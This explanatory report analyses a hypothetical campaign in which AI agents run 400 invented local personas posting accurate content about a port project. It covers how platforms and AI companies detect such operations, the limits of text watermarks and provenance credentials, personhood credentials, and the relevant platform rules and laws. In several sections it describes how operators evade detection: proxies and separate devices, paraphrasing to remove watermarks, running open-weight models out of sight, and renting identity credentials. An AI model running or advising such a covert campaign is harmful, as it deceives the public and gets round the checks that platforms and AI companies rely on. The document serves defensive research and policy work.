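Private signals also help platforms decide which accounts to examine together, the hardest step in testing for a slow campaign. Suppose a platform finds 2,000 local accounts that registered with phone numbers from one bulk supplier, and all 400 personas are among them. By the earlier calculation, five days of posts would be enough to show that this group discusses the port unusually often. A researcher who can't see the phone numbers would have no reason to group those accounts.

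A platform can find suspicious accounts before they post. Meta took action against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be held until they looked established. Meta reported this as a fraud case, but aged accounts would also suit an influence operation, and until they post there is no content to check.

### What AI companies see

A customer who wants a model's help with a covert campaign often has to explain the campaign to it. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators who wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The operators described in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) also had ChatGPT edit their work reports.

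Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location. But Anthropic found that they repeatedly named their institutions, roles and locations in their conversations with Claude.

Repeated patterns of use can also connect accounts. The Bangladeshi man who automated fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but his software kept requesting the same fixed batches of headlines, stories and image prompts. In an operation that Anthropic linked to government officials in the United Arab Emirates, the user gave Claude the same instruction file across hundreds of sessions. The file named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work.

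Similar requests would be just as revealing in a truthful campaign, but some warning signs depend on falsehood. In the Malaysian operation, Claude resisted some requests after identifying a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation. A campaign that quoted only public records would lack that warning sign.

AI companies may see a campaign while someone is still preparing it. Anthropic says it can no longer see the campaign once it is live, and relies on public research and other companies to learn where the material went. Platforms usually see a campaign only after its posts are circulating, so the two kinds of company have complementary evidence.

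### How investigators found the 2026 cases

Of the nine influence operations Anthropic found, it found seven through its own detection systems and investigations and two through tips. One of the seven was the French advertising agency's network of about 70 news sites. The sites looked independent, but the agency had registered their domains over ten weeks and hosted them all through a single deployment, which led back to one operator.

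The sites' behavior also exposed them. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the accounts that posted comments were created in June and July 2025, around the time the agency set up the sites.

The case of the International Burke Institute, the false think tank, passed from one company to another. OpenAI found the institute's website while investigating AI-written social media posts. OpenAI's models had not written the website's articles, and 34 of the 36 articles it sampled were copied from elsewhere on the internet. If the operators had written the posts themselves, OpenAI might never have noticed the institute.

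Meta found the institute's accounts on its platforms after reviewing information from OpenAI. The operators had paid for ads mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, which was odd because the institute claimed to be in Israel. Neither company could see the whole operation from its own records. OpenAI found related Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's Facebook Pages.

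Other cases began with outside investigators. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic the tip that exposed the radio operation in the Central African Republic. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, first drew attention to the fictitious research institute in Moldova. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan operator after seeing a banned user return to ChatGPT.

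### Which clues would a careful operator leave?

The port campaign would not leave several of these clues. It runs no websites, so there is no shared hosting to find. It spreads its posts about the port over eighteen months and varies their wording. Its staff also don't need to tell a chatbot where they work.

Other clues are harder to avoid, because 400 personas need 400 working accounts. Each account needs a way to register and an internet connection, and keeping these separate takes money and discipline. Some operators already try, including two Iranian networks that Meta describes catching. One used proxies, which hide a user's real network address, and devices with no connection to its other accounts. The second gave each of its media brands separate operators and devices, and kept accounts in reserve in case Meta removed the others.

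A long campaign also gives its operators more chances to make mistakes. If each persona logs in once a day, the network makes 216,000 logins in 540 days. At one error per 10,000 logins, it would make about 22 mistakes, such as opening two personas from the same connection. One mistake might link only two accounts, but investigators could then look for others that resemble them. Agents might make fewer mistakes than tired employees, or they might repeat one mistake across the whole network.

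### Is behavioral detection still effective?

Meta concluded in August 2026 that behavioral detection remains effective against influence operations that use AI. It says it identified the networks in its report by analyzing behavioral signals, technical indicators and connections between accounts, which operators find difficult to hide completely.

The report gives good evidence that convincing AI content doesn't protect an operation whose accounts can be linked in other ways. Meta also says it usually blocks ads from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anybody sees them. But Doppelganger is a high-volume operation that puts little effort into its personas, so success against it is weak evidence that defenders could stop a patient campaign. Meta describes defenders' advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite".

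The larger problem is that Meta's evidence comes only from networks it caught. Suppose a platform catches 20 networks in six months. If 25 were active, it caught 80%; if 200 were active, it caught 10%. The published case studies could be identical in both cases. All 20 networks would have left detectable behavioral signals, because the platform used those signals to find them.

Planted test campaigns could provide a direct estimate of a platform's detection rate. A trusted outside team could run 50 harmless campaigns without telling the platform's investigators which accounts were involved. If the investigators caught 10, the estimated detection rate would be 20%, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 33%. The result would apply only to campaigns like the planted ones, so some tests would have to be slow, truthful and careful. All the tests would have to avoid deceiving the public, which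 was the objection to the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Showing the posts only to volunteers would solve that problem but make the test less realistic.

Independent auditors could instead use the platform's private records to examine a random sample of accounts, but this would work badly for campaigns with relatively few accounts. If 400 of ten million accounts belonged to the port campaign, a sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.4 campaign accounts. Sampling more heavily from suspicious groups that the platform had chosen not to act against would work better, but it would reveal little about campaigns that had raised no suspicion.

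Overlap between separate investigations offers a third estimate. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If one team finds 30 campaigns, another finds 20, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6 = 100. The teams have found 44 different campaigns between them, so they have missed about 56.

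OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one such overlap, in which Anthropic exposed an operation by an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. But the formula assumes that each team searches independently and that all campaigns are equally easy to find. If companies share tips or look for the same mistakes, their findings overlap more and the estimated total is too low. If there were another 200 campaigns that neither team could detect, the estimate would still be 100.

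### Models that run out of sight

AI companies cannot see a campaign's model use when the sponsor runs an open-weight model privately, and one Chinese case shows how large this gap may be. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own systems.

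OpenAI learned about the programme only because a user edited the programme's reports with OpenAI's tools. If the user had used a local model for the editing too, OpenAI would not have seen any of this activity.

Platforms would still have their own signals, since a persona must register, log in and post no matter which model writes its words. But they would lose the early warning and tips like the one that led Meta to the false institute. Platforms would then have to do more of the detection themselves, though each sees only its own part of a campaign.

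### Wider monitoring and shared evidence

In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues propose continuously monitoring platforms for statistically unlikely coordination, with public audits. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. The proposal is well suited to detecting truthful campaigns because it relies on whether accounts are independent, not on whether their posts are accurate.

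Schroeder and colleagues accept that genuine grassroots campaigns are hard to distinguish from malicious ones, and that attackers will learn to imitate them. They want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for handling false positives. They also warn that governments could abuse badly designed rules for political ends. They aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, rather than to stop them all.

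They also suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms in artificial networks. The simulations could include the slow, varied campaigns that are missing from the data on known operations. But artificial networks can be unrealistic, as TeleTwin's was, so simulations are more useful for comparing detectors and finding their weaknesses than for estimating how many real campaigns a platform misses.

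Their third proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports. It could help most when a campaign spans several platforms. If the sponsor splits the 400 personas evenly among four platforms with 200,000 local users each, each platform has only 100 to find, and the average coordination score that practical tests need rises from 1.12 to 4.5.

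Combining evidence would require platforms to share information about users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Schroeder and colleagues recommend limiting the observatory to narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data. An observatory could also record which investigators found each campaign before they shared their findings, which would make estimates based on the overlap between those findings more reliable.

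### AI as an investigator

Investigators who share cases also need common names for what they see. DISARM is an open-source catalogue of the methods used in influence operations. Each method has a code, such as T0117 for attracting traditional media. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) compares DISARM's layout to that of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods.

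Matching a large dataset to this catalogue takes experts a long time. Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, gave the job to an agent that used Claude Opus 4.5. After an initial look at the data, the agent carried out 14 rounds of investigation. In each round it:

1. chose a DISARM technique, such as flooding a discussion with posts;
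2. predicted what traces the technique would leave;
3. wrote and ran database queries to look for them;
4. scored the evidence from 0 to 10.

The system then split the findings into up to three specific claims per round and turned each claim into a rule for picking out accounts. A claim passed if it had an explicit threshold, the result was statistically significant, and the odds that an account belonged to the campaign were at least three times as high among accounts that matched the rule as among the rest.

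| Dataset | Campaign accounts | Claims that passed | Rounds with at least one passing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese operation on Twitter | 617 of 774 | 8 of 42 | 5 of 14 |
| Russian bots on Moldovan Telegram channels | 584 of 30,297 | 16 of 42 | 9 of 14 |

The agent's most useful result came from Telegram, where it found more than 30 bot accounts that human investigators had missed. Since 584 bots had already been verified, this suggests that the original investigation missed at least 5% of the bots.

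In the Chinese data, the agent found a burst of new accounts in August 2018. The operation owned 97% of the accounts created that month, but it also owned 80% of the accounts in the whole dataset, so the finding is less impressive than the 97% suggests. The agent missed pairs of accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same posts within about ten minutes, a standard sign of coordination.

Across both datasets, 60 of the 84 claims failed. The researchers could discard them because they already knew which accounts belonged to the campaigns. In a new investigation, a person would have to rule out five unsupported leads for every two good ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore describe the system as a guide for human analysts, not an independent detector.

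The 15 rounds took about 35 minutes of model time and cost $11.40, so even a local newspaper could afford this kind of help. Its reporters would still lack the platform's records of devices, phone numbers and payments, so the agent couldn't query them.

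## Could provenance technology expose a campaign of true content?

Provenance technology probably wouldn't expose the port campaign through its posts, but it could make the 400 accounts much harder to keep. Provenance is verifiable information about the origin and editing of content. Different tools are designed to check where a file came from, whether a model wrote a text, and whether an account belongs to a real person. The port campaign can share genuine files and use models that leave no mark in their text. Its main lie is that 400 residents are speaking, so checks on accounts matter most.

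### Where a file came from

The main standard for files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its signed records Content Credentials. C2PA describes a process with four main steps:

1. A camera or editing program records facts about a file, such as when it created the file and what edits it made.
2. The program adds a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
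3. The program signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted ones.

Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a website is genuine. If all the checks pass, the reader knows that nobody has altered the file since the program signed it. C2PA (2025) stresses that a valid credential does not mean the recorded information is true.

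Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of lorries queuing outside the region's existing harbour, and a persona posts it. The credential correctly gives the date, the camera and the newspaper's crop. It has no entry for the sponsor, who chose this picture over 30 others that show an empty road. A badge confirming the photo is authentic might even make the post more convincing.

Official documents could help the campaign in the same way. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a British trial, announced in October 2026, that attaches credentials to some government content. If the regional council did this too, its lorry forecast would carry the council's signature when the personas shared it.

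Credentials are more useful against campaigns that misuse images. A trusted timestamp can expose an old photo presented as new, and a record of AI editing can expose a doctored one. The port campaign's profile photos are its most vulnerable files, since some image generators attach a credential identifying the picture as AI-generated. But real people use AI portraits too, and a screenshot or file conversion can remove the credential.

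If someone removes a file's credentials, software can use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image to find a stored copy of them, as C2PA recommends. This helps only if the program that made the file supports it. Because credentials are optional, a missing one is weak evidence of anything, and C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without them.

Detailed records can also endanger honest people. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software, then anonymously sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. The footage could identify her. C2PA's core standard doesn't cover personal identity, but extensions can add it, and a source may not know to remove it.

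### Whether a model wrote the text

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. A statistical watermark uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but a program with the key can measure.

Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, explains a simple version. Before each token, a program uses the key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured halves. It then makes the favoured tokens more likely. A detector with the key can recreate each split and count how many favoured tokens the text contains. Text from a person should contain about 50%, and the detector calculates how far a text exceeds that:

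score = (*F* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *F* is the number of favoured tokens. In Puccetti's marked example, 72 of 100 tokens were favoured, so the score is (72 − 50)/5, or 4.4. The example uses a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 32,000 times.

Google DeepMind published a more elaborate method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. In Puccetti's illustration, the model draws eight candidates for the next token from its own predictions, then uses three favoured lists in turn to cut the eight to four, then two, then one. If only one token makes sense, all eight candidates are the same and the choice leaves no trace. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of this method, and that the mark is sparser in factual passages because the model has fewer tokens to choose from.

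The port campaign's posts are factual and often short, so they are hard to test individually. The table applies the simple formula to Puccetti's two examples and three invented ones.

| Text | Tokens | Favoured tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puccetti's unmarked example | 91 | 56% | 1.15 |
| Puccetti's marked example | 100 | 72% | 4.4 |
| A persona's short reply | 30 | 72% | 2.4 |
| A long post full of figures | 200 | 60% | 2.8 |
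| All 1,620 posts by one persona, at 30 tokens each | 48,600 | 52% | 8.8 |

Neither invented post reaches 4 by itself, but the persona's whole history easily reaches it, even with a much fainter mark. Real detectors would have to discount repeated phrases because they aren't independent evidence. Still, short posts are much less of an obstacle if investigators test whole accounts instead of single posts.

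Posts that only link to newspaper articles are harder to test. If a persona writes "Worth reading" above a link, only those two words can be tested, because a journalist wrote the article. Under the simple formula, a comment of fewer than 16 tokens can't reach a score of 4 even if every token is favoured.

Rewriting also weakens a watermark. Puccetti describes a 2023 method by Kuditipudi and colleagues that could detect marked text from as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits had replaced half of the text. But paraphrasing is more thorough than random edits, and Puccetti lists it as one of the main ways to remove a mark. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken its mark.

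### Which models leave a mark

Coverage improved quickly in 2026 because of new European Union rules, but large gaps remain. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, which apply worldwide. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

OpenAI watermarks text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU. Customers who connect their own software to its models have to opt in, and the operator of 400 automated personas would have no reason to. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

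Using an open-weight model is an even simpler way to avoid the watermark, because the sponsor runs the software that picks each token and can leave out the watermarking step. Text without a watermark could therefore come from a person, an unmarked model, or a marked model whose output somebody rewrote.

Few people can check for a watermark because AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic gives access to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, news media and independent researchers. Restricting access is useful because an operator with unlimited access could reword each post until the detector missed the watermark. But every company has its own key, so investigators may have to ask several companies to check the same text. Puccetti suggests a central service that would send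 a text to every participating company's detector.

Even a clear match wouldn't connect the 400 personas to each other. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the customer, so two marked posts could come from one sponsor or from two unrelated customers. Puccetti describes watermarks that can carry a longer hidden message. If that message identified the customer, it could link the personas, but whoever held the key could also trace honest users' anonymous writing.

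### AI-text detectors and honest users

Other detectors work without a key by looking for habits of style, such as favourite words and sentence patterns, so they can in principle catch text from open-weight models. But He and colleagues describe them as unreliable, especially on short text or text written to evade them. The same paper cites research in which people recognised AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

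Better detectors still wouldn't show which accounts are false. Suppose a fifth of the region's real social media users get help from AI with their posts. A perfect detector would flag about 39,900 of them along with the 400 personas, so only 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

Many of those people would have good reasons to use AI. Masnick points to people writing in a second language and some disabled people, and objects that a simple "AI" label groups them with deceptive users. Anthropic also warns that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A fisherman who has Claude translate his complaint about the port would publish marked text, although the opinion is his.

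### Whether a person stands behind the account

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way for people to prove that they are real without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such systems, describes three parties: the user, an issuer and the online service. In the port example, a credential would work like this:

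1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that a resident is a real person and hasn't already received one of its credentials.
2. The resident keeps the credential on a phone.
3. When the resident opens an account, the phone sends the platform a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method of proving a statement, here "I hold a valid credential", without revealing anything else.
4. The platform also receives a code that is unique to that credential on that platform. If the resident opens a second account, the same code appears and the platform can refuse. Other platforms receive different codes, so they can't combine their records to follow the resident.

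The limit on credentials per person is essential. A test that only confirms someone is human does little against a campaign, because one employee can take it for every persona. At two minutes per test, 400 personas would take about 13 hours.

Platforms have mostly adopted weaker measures. In 2026 Reddit announced that it would require accounts with signs of automation to confirm that a person runs them, and that it would label permitted bots. This makes agents harder to run, but it doesn't establish that a different person runs each account.

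In November 2025, X began showing the country where each account appears to be based. This could expose a persona that claims to live by the port but posts from another continent. It wouldn't help if the sponsor were a rival harbour in the same country, and it can mislead readers about residents who are travelling or who hide their location for safety.

Identifiers for AI agents take the opposite approach and have the software prove what it is. An agent can sign its requests to a website with a key registered to the company that runs it, and the website can check the signature. This can help a shopping agent get access to a shop's website, but the port campaign's agents would not identify themselves. A missing identifier would count against them only if the platform required every account to prove that it belongs to either a known agent or a person, so the platform would need personhood credentials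 as well.

Schroeder and colleagues recommend encouraging stronger identity checks of this kind, including passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. They also want companies to disclose within 24 hours whether an account interacting with users is human or automated. A company can do that reliably only if it knows which accounts are automated, and the operators of covert personas try to hide this.

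### A limit of one account per person

If the sponsor has three employees, a strict limit of one account per person would shrink the port campaign from 400 personas to three. At the same posting rate and 50 views per post, its posts about the port would get about 9,700 views instead of 1.3 million.

To keep all 400 accounts, the sponsor would need other people's credentials. How many depends on the rules:

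| Rule | People needed for 400 accounts |
|---|---|
| Each account must pass a human test | 1 |
| One account per credential, with all accounts on one platform | 400 |
| The same, but people can get a credential from each of two issuers | 200 |
| One account per credential, with accounts spread over four platforms | 100 |

The rule also has to be compulsory. If verification only adds a badge, the personas can go without one, and readers have little reason to distrust them until most real residents have verified themselves.

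A sponsor could rent credentials from people who need money. At an assumed price of $20 a month each, 400 credentials would cost $144,000 over eighteen months, nearly four times the estimated $38,880 cost of the language model. A wealthy sponsor could still afford that. Schroeder and colleagues note that private sellers already offer manipulation services very cheaply, and consider regulating this market a priority. They also warn that attackers can hijack verified accounts.

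Renting credentials also risks exposure, because everyone who rents one out is a potential witness. If each of the 400 independently has a 1% chance of telling a reporter or the platform, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. If each has a 0.1% chance, the figure falls to 33%. They may also know nothing about the port or the sponsor, so a confession might expose only a middleman. Even so, the campaign would depend on hundreds of people keeping quiet, when software could otherwise have run it almost alone.

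Requiring users to prove they are human could place a heavy burden on honest users. Schroeder and colleagues call such proof "no panacea", because millions of people have no formal identity documents and biometric checks, such as iris scans, raise privacy risks. If 5% of the region's real users couldn't or wouldn't get a credential, the requirement would exclude almost 10,000 people, or about 25 for each persona it stopped.

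Anonymous speakers have particular reasons to worry about credentials. An employee of the port company who wants to criticise the project must trust that the issuer and the platform can't connect the credential to her posts. The cryptography can prevent this, but she can't easily check whether the system uses it properly. A strict limit on accounts per person would also stop her from keeping one account under her own name and another for criticism.

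A platform could reduce this harm by letting everybody post but showing how many verified people hold a view. A council could do the same with public comments on the port. It would also need proof that commenters live in the region, because a personhood credential doesn't show where somebody lives.

Credentials also can't show who is writing. A real resident could verify an account and hand it over to an agent. A sponsor could also pay 400 residents to write the posts themselves, using accurate facts that it supplies. Each account would belong to a different local person and the photographs would be genuine, but readers would not know about the payments, and none of these technologies records them.

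## What do platform rules and laws forbid when every post is true?

The port campaign breaks the rules of most large platforms even though its posts are accurate, because those rules forbid false identities and hidden control. Whether it is also illegal depends on who the sponsor is, where the readers live and whether a person reviewed the posts. Proving a violation requires showing who controls the accounts, which usually takes a platform's private records or a government investigation.

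### Meta's rule on false identities

Meta forbids using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about "the identity, or origin" of whoever is behind them. The violation becomes coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) when false identities are central to the operation and its operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. The port campaign fits this definition because its 400 residents are invented and most of their posts exist only to make them look real. Meta calls a campaign foreign interference if its operators are in a different country from their audience, but it bans domestic campaigns too.

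According to the rule's change log, an earlier version applied the CIB label only to operators who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate" and also banned deception about an account's purpose or the popularity of its content. The current version contains neither provision. Meta therefore no longer has to show that the port campaign had a political aim, but hiding the campaign's purpose does not by itself break the rule if the identities are real. Meta's advertising rule still bans deception about purpose and popularity, so a sponsor who used false accounts to buy ads would face broader restrictions than one who only posted.

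Meta has already applied the rule to a network that shared genuine news. Meta says it removed 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, three Groups and 14 Instagram accounts belonging to the ANO Dialog operation, which promoted Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev. The network also ran a fictitious research institute, so this example doesn't fully test how the rule applies when every post is true.

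Meta can act on its own judgement without convincing a court, but it needs evidence that connects the personas, such as shared devices or payments. A resident who suspects them can only report them. If the personas had joined a genuine residents' group, the policy would allow Meta to remove them without removing the group.

### X, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit

The other platforms use different tests, and YouTube's fits the campaign least well.

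| Platform | Operative words | Does the port campaign break the rule? | What the platform must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | No "manufactured identities to engage in disruptive or deceptive behavior" | Yes | The residents are invented |
| TikTok | No "accounts coordinating secretly to promote a candidate or political issue" | Yes | The accounts are working together |
| YouTube | No "high volumes of similar content with minimal changes" | Doubtful, because the posts vary | The content is repetitive |
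| Reddit | No using scripts or AI to "spin up dozens or hundreds of accounts" | Yes, if agents opened the accounts | Software created them |

X's *Authenticity* (2025) allows pseudonyms and up to ten accounts per user if the accounts have different purposes. The port campaign has 400 accounts, all with the same purpose. The policy also protects people who are "authentically coordinating with others" to support or oppose a cause, which would cover a real residents' association.

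X's developer rules also require automated accounts to carry a label, name their operator and link to an account that a person manages. These accounts may reply only to users who engaged with them first. AI-generated replies need X's approval in advance, and even approved bots can't impersonate people. Agents that posed as neighbours and joined residents' conversations uninvited would violate most of these rules.

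TikTok's rules are the broadest. They ban hiding an account's "real identity or intent" to influence politics, posing as a fake person to mislead, and using automation to run many accounts. They also ban paid political advertising, even when the advertiser discloses it. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) reproduces the rules in full.

TikTok won't recommend posts in its main feed that misuse authoritative sources, for example by selectively citing scientific data to support a conclusion "counter to the findings of the study". A persona that quoted the lorry forecast from a study that found the extra traffic manageable might break this rule. One that never mentioned jobs probably wouldn't, because the rule covers how a post uses its source, not what the account leaves out. This wording dates from September 2025. TikTok issued a new version a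 year later, but ConductAtlas' *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*, an automated tracker, reported substantive changes only to the rules on regulated goods.

YouTube's *Spam Policy* covers coordinated networks of channels and deceptive comments, but its examples involve repetition, scams or attempts to drive traffic. Google, which owns YouTube, has a closer match in its *Deceptive practices* rule for publishers, which forbids them to coordinate with other sites or accounts on political subjects while concealing who they are. That rule could apply to fake local news sites like the French advertising agency's, but not to 400 people who comment under videos.

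Reddit's rules cover the software as well as the deception. Reddit counts AI agents as "apps", which must identify themselves and register. *Disrupting Communities* bans using multiple accounts to manipulate votes, so personas that upvoted each other's posts about dredging would break a second rule.

AI labels would do little to limit these campaigns. TikTok requires them for realistic images, audio and video. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* has a similar rule and exempts AI help with scripts. A text post about lorries needs no label under either rule.

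### What AI companies forbid

AI companies' usage policies also apply to truthful campaigns. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit deceit and impersonation, and also ban political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's September 2025 policy permits more political work but prohibits uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes. The port campaign breaks both companies' policies because its agents pose as residents. To prove this, the AI company would have to see the instructions that create or run the personas.

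A policy is much harder to enforce when the model runs on the sponsor's own machines. The acceptable use policy for Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models forbids users from presenting output as human-written, which every persona does. Some other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, have permissive licences with no such restriction.

The companies disagree about whether manipulation also belongs in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle the risk through usage rules and misuse investigations. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework out of concern about models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes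 settings.

OpenAI still has obligations on this subject despite its change, because in 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess.

The port campaign depends on keeping 400 believable accounts going, so a test of how persuasive a model is in conversation could miss most of the danger. Anthropic's simulated influence operations come closer to measuring whether a model can sustain such accounts.

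### European Union law

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates platforms and does not directly ban the port campaign. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic discourse. Under Article 34, they must consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", whether or not the content is true. The European Commission can demand internal data and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission would have to show that the platform's defences were inadequate, and one undetected campaign about a regional port would be unlikely to prove that.

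The EU's AI Act applies to the sponsor more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Posing as four hundred invented neighbours is a deceptive technique, but a prosecutor would also have to show that it impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a harmful choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. That would be difficult because the measured effects of covert exposure are small.

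Article 50, which applies from August 2026, is a better fit. It requires professional users of AI to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Nobody reviews the posts in the fully autonomous port campaign, so it probably breaks this rule. The sponsor could hire staff to approve the 48 daily posts, but it would then have to claim editorial responsibility for posts it was trying to disown. National authorities would enforce the rule with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

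Article 50 also requires companies that make AI generators to mark the generators' output so that software can recognise it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies until February 2027 to mark output from generators already on the market. This would not have excused the sponsor from disclosure.

If residents were voting in a referendum, the EU's regulation on political advertising would matter too. Since October 2025, it has required political ads to carry a label and name their sponsor. It covers paid messages and organised campaigns designed to influence a vote or a legislative process, but exempts people's purely private opinions. The personas' posts would look like exempt private opinions until somebody traced them to the sponsor.

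### British law and misleading truths

Under section 15 of the UK's National Security Act 2023, the way someone presents information can count as a misrepresentation "even if some or all of the information is true". Misrepresenting a person's identity or purpose also counts. Making a misrepresentation for a foreign power can be an offence of foreign interference if the aim is, for instance, to interfere in a political process or the work of public officials.

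Prosecutors could therefore argue that the port campaign misrepresents who is speaking, or that it presents true facts misleadingly. The first is easier to prove, because whether a resident exists can be checked, while jurors might disagree about whether leaving out the jobs forecast was misleading or ordinary advocacy. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

The offence requires a link to a foreign power, such as a government or its ruling party. A landowner or a privately owned foreign harbour acting for itself would not qualify. A government could pay for the campaign through contractors, as in several operations Meta exposed. Prosecutors would still have to show that the people running the accounts knew or should have known whom they were working for.

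British law also requires platforms to take steps against content that involves foreign interference, a priority offence under the Online Safety Act 2023. Since July 2025, people directed by a foreign power to carry out political influence work in the UK have had to register that work.

### American law and anonymous speech

In the United States, the Constitution protects much of what the port campaign does. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* that Ohio could not punish a woman for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. She had signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", as if a group were speaking. Nobody suggested that the leaflets were false. The case doesn't settle whether a company may invent 400 residents, but it makes a general ban on true anonymous speech very hard to defend.

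The First Amendment restricts the government but not private platforms, so Meta can remove accurate posts by false personas even though Congress might not be able to ban them.

Courts have upheld disclosure laws more often than bans. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and to label the material they distribute. "Agent" here means a person or firm, not software. The principal can be a foreign government or company, though some commercial activity is exempt. The duty applies even when the material is true, and the Supreme Court noted in *Meese v. Keene* (1987) that the material covered could be completely accurate.

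If a foreign harbour hired an American firm to run the personas, the firm could therefore be in breach. If the operators worked entirely from abroad, the registration law would be hard to apply, and the Justice Department would need another charge. When it indicted the Internet Research Agency in 2018, it alleged a conspiracy to obstruct the work of US agencies, along with fraud and identity theft, and did not have to prove that each post was false.

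California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, may not apply to the port personas. As passed, it bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only when the purpose is both to deceive them about the content of the message and to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The personas mislead people about what they are, but the sponsor could reply that every statement about the port is accurate and that a council decision isn't an election. California's attorney general would have a stronger case if residents were voting in a referendum, but would still have to explain how accurate posts deceived them about the content.

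### Four harder cases

Small changes to the campaign alter which rules it breaks.

| Version of the campaign | Platform rules | EU duty to disclose AI text | Foreign-influence laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| False personas, foreign government | Broken on most platforms | Probably broken without human review | Probably broken |
| False personas, domestic sponsor | Broken on most platforms | Probably broken without human review | Do not apply |
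| Real residents paid to post | Clearly broken only on TikTok | Does not apply if residents write the posts | Apply only with a foreign sponsor |
| Openly labelled AI accounts | Numbers break rules on X, TikTok and Reddit | Met | A foreign sponsor may still have to register |
| Advocacy group whose members approve AI drafts | Generally allowed | Exempt if the group takes responsibility | Do not apply |

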